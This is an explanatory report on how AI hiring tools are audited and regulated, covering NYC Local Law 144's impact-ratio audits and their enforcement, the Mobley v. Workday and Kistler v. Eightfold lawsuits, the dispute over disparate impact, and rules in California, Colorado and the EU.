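New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and set out the detailed rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules cover software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, category, recommendation or ranking. They apply only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including a person's judgement.

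The rules therefore cover a language model whose yes-or-no answer decides who gets an interview, but not one whose answer a recruiter treats as one factor among several of equal weight. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical models while only one needs an audit. An employer could also argue that the rules don't cover a written summary of a résumé, since it is neither a score nor a category, even though a busy recruiter may read nothing else.

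The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit normally uses records of past applicants, which several employers may pool. An employer may use invented test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit.

Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the rules don't require employers to offer one.

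### How the audit computes its ratio

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The city defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the rules' example, a résumé screener selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%), the highest rate of any racial group, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84.

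A long-standing federal guideline generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection procedure harms a group, so this tool would pass. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. In the rules' second example, a tool that scores "culture fit", White applicants have a ratio of 0.58.

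An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. In the résumé example, the only ratio below the federal guideline of 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of 17, and they were 0.7% of all applicants, so the auditor could omit that ratio. The exemption has a statistical basis, since selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Pooling records from more employers, which the rules already allow, would address small numbers better than dropping the group.

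The audits leave out age, disability and religion, so they provide no evidence about bias on those grounds. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits, include demographic coverage among the problems that other cities should fix if they copy the law (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

### Passing the audit and failing a paired test

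The hypothetical screener that preferred group A's names but advanced 80 applicants from each group would have a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, yet it would fail a paired test. The certificate screener would pass a paired test on names, but its impact ratio of 0.75 is below the federal guideline.

Bias can be easier to miss in tools that score applicants. For these tools, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample, which may be far from the employer's cutoff. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it doesn't capture differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

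Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply with matching sets of résumés, and 250 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio at the median is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the top 100, and the tool adds a few points to strong résumés with group A names. If 80 of the 100 come from group A and 20 from group B, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, a ratio of 0.25. A paired test at the employer's real cutoff would find a gap of 12 percentage points.

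The four-fifths guideline is also too lenient to catch most of the biases that paired tests have found, including all but one of the gaps that Gao and colleagues reported. An audit could use a stricter limit but would then flag more differences that come from the applicants or from chance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole process around it. With the same tool, a recruiter who follows biased recommendations would produce different ratios from one who corrects them.

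### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use a covered tool, may have decided that theirs is outside the rules, or may have sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

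Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Wright and colleagues calculate that a violation could cost at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination suit. Published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are, because employers with poor results have the most to lose by posting them.

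Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller sample, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one below that level.

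All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, none from sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a selection rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing data make even these figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and a few audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each group's selection rate:

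selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of people whose group is unknown, which is 250 in the city's résumé example. If all 250 were Black, the ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected. That assumption is extreme. If Black applicants made up the same share of the unknown group as of the known one, about 38 of the 250 would be Black and the range would be 0.77 to 0.94, so the tool could still fall below the federal guideline of 0.8. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

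Some audits had little to do with the tool they were supposed to test. At least one used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Other audits didn't show how any one company's applicants had fared. Several companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue posted audits with many identical numbers, apparently from the same pooled analysis.

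Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send audits to a public archive and keep old ones available. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes it impossible to track a tool over time unless someone has saved the old audit.

### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review (report 2024-N-6) that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's office looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The office also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and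 Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law.

The department received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But two complaints are very weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and applicants seldom know what software rejected them.

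In June 2025, the department's commissioner told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits, and consult the city's technology office. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That was probably the most important recommendation, because applicants have no basis for a complaint when an employer posts nothing.

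Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026. His department had 409 staff in May, and its budget for the 2027 fiscal year allows for 561. However, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), given to the Council in May, lists cases about delivery pay, work schedules, junk fees and similar matters, but none involving Local Law 144. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools because the law firm expects more aggressive investigations. A bill introduced in May would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement, but the office couldn't impose penalties itself.

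### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent their screening software from a vendor. The central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is whether the vendor is also liable when that software discriminates.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools, according to HR Dive. He and the plaintiffs who later joined him allege that the software screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday says the case has no merit, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. The software may not be a language model, since Mobley sent some of his applications years before employers could screen with chatbots.

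The main claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The plaintiffs must link the software to a difference in outcomes for older applicants, and they will need records from Workday or its customers to do so.

The plaintiffs first had to show that the discrimination laws apply to a software company that wasn't itself hiring. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains their two theories. The court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. It accepted that Workday could be an agent of its customers, because those customers had plausibly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true,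 so Workday can still dispute how much its customers delegated.

Judge Rita Lin also gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other older applicants join. Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to avoid telling applicants about the case (People of Color in Tech, 2026).

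In March 2026 the plaintiffs filed a new complaint with more detail on disability, alleging that the tools used information such as employment gaps and medical leave (HR Dive, 2026). If so, removing names would not solve the problem, because a long gap for cancer treatment would remain on the résumé.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 mostly favoured the plaintiffs. She let the disability claim proceed and allowed people across the country to sue under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). She dismissed some race claims on procedural grounds (GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday’s application to dismiss hiring bias allegations*). In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier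 ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). The court has scheduled a March 2027 hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

If courts uphold the theory that vendors can be liable as employers' agents, vendors will have a much stronger reason to test their products. A vendor can see results across all its customers, while a single employer may have too few applicants to detect a gap between demographic groups. Employers would not necessarily escape liability, since they remain responsible for their own selection procedures.

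### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second suit concerns secrecy rather than bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, the vendor of Match Score, on January 20, 2026. They allege that Eightfold collected data about applicants from sources such as social media profiles and sold rankings to employers without letting applicants correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them.

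Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A win for the plaintiffs could let applicants find factual errors in their files. It would do less to reveal bias, because an applicant who sees her score still doesn't know what the same résumé would have scored under another name.

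### The dispute over disparate impact

The federal government has changed its position on cases like Mobley's. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued with other agencies in April, said that existing civil rights law applied to automated systems and listed unrepresentative data among the possible causes of unlawful discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo argued in June 2026 that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

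Opponents of disparate-impact enforcement argue that Title VII protects individuals from being treated differently because of their race or sex, but does not guarantee equal results. An employer that fears a lawsuit over its selection rates may treat applicants differently by race to equalize those rates. Unequal rates can also have innocent causes, such as requiring a certificate that the job needs.

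Defenders of disparate impact law answer that employers can already justify a requirement that the job needs. The law forbids requirements that shut out a group for no good reason, such as a certificate unrelated to the work. Defenders can also point out that intent is a poor test for software, because applicants can lose a job even if nobody at the company wanted its model to mark down women's colleges or gaps for medical leave.

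The defenders have the stronger case on the text of the statute, because Congress wrote the rules for proving disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A memo can change which cases federal agencies bring, but it can't repeal those rules. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The worry about quotas is still reasonable. An employer that finds a low ratio should look for the criterion that causes it and ask whether the job needs it, rather than adjust test scores by race, which the same 1991 law forbids.

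### Rules in California, Colorado and the European Union

California has moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring tools, and evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case. Unlike New York City, the state doesn't require all employers to publish the same ratio. Employers in California face an "increasingly complex compliance landscape", according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). A separate bill, SB 947, would stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers, but that provision would not apply to screening applicants.

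Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required those who develop or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025 lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026, while businesses pressed for a rewrite.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act identifies certain uses as high-risk. Filtering job applications is one of them. The developer of such a tool must examine its data for likely biases, keep records and make human oversight possible. Developers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an outside auditor. But the Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. That could reduce the missing-data problem that weakens New York's audits.

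These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Colorado's timetable is also under revision, so employers should check the current dates and text before planning around either law.

### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

Content moderation has no equivalent of the impact ratio. The nearest thing to a required audit is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which, as Gaebler and colleagues mention, requires very large online platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to undergo audits of their compliance.

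These audits cover discrimination indirectly. Each platform must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor checks each year whether the platform has done so. A platform can therefore satisfy the auditor with a sound process for assessing discrimination, without measuring how often it wrongly removes posts by Muslims or misses abuse of women.

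Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, with an estimate of its error rate. Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, but the Act doesn't require a breakdown by protected group.

Figures broken down by language can reveal some problems, such as a model that works much worse in Maltese than in German. They can't show whether a system flags reclaimed slurs in English more often than other friendly posts, because both count toward the English figure. Arabic, Turkish and Romani aren't official EU languages, so the required breakdown doesn't cover posts in them, although many people in the EU speak them.

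A platform that counts an error only when a user wins an appeal can also miss more of the errors made against groups that appeal less. Suppose it wrongly removes 1,000 posts by each of two groups. If 30% of group A's users appeal and 10% of group B's do, and all of them win, the platform will record 300 errors for group A and 100 for group B. Auditors could avoid this by having people label a random sample of decisions and reporting the error rates by the group each post mentions.
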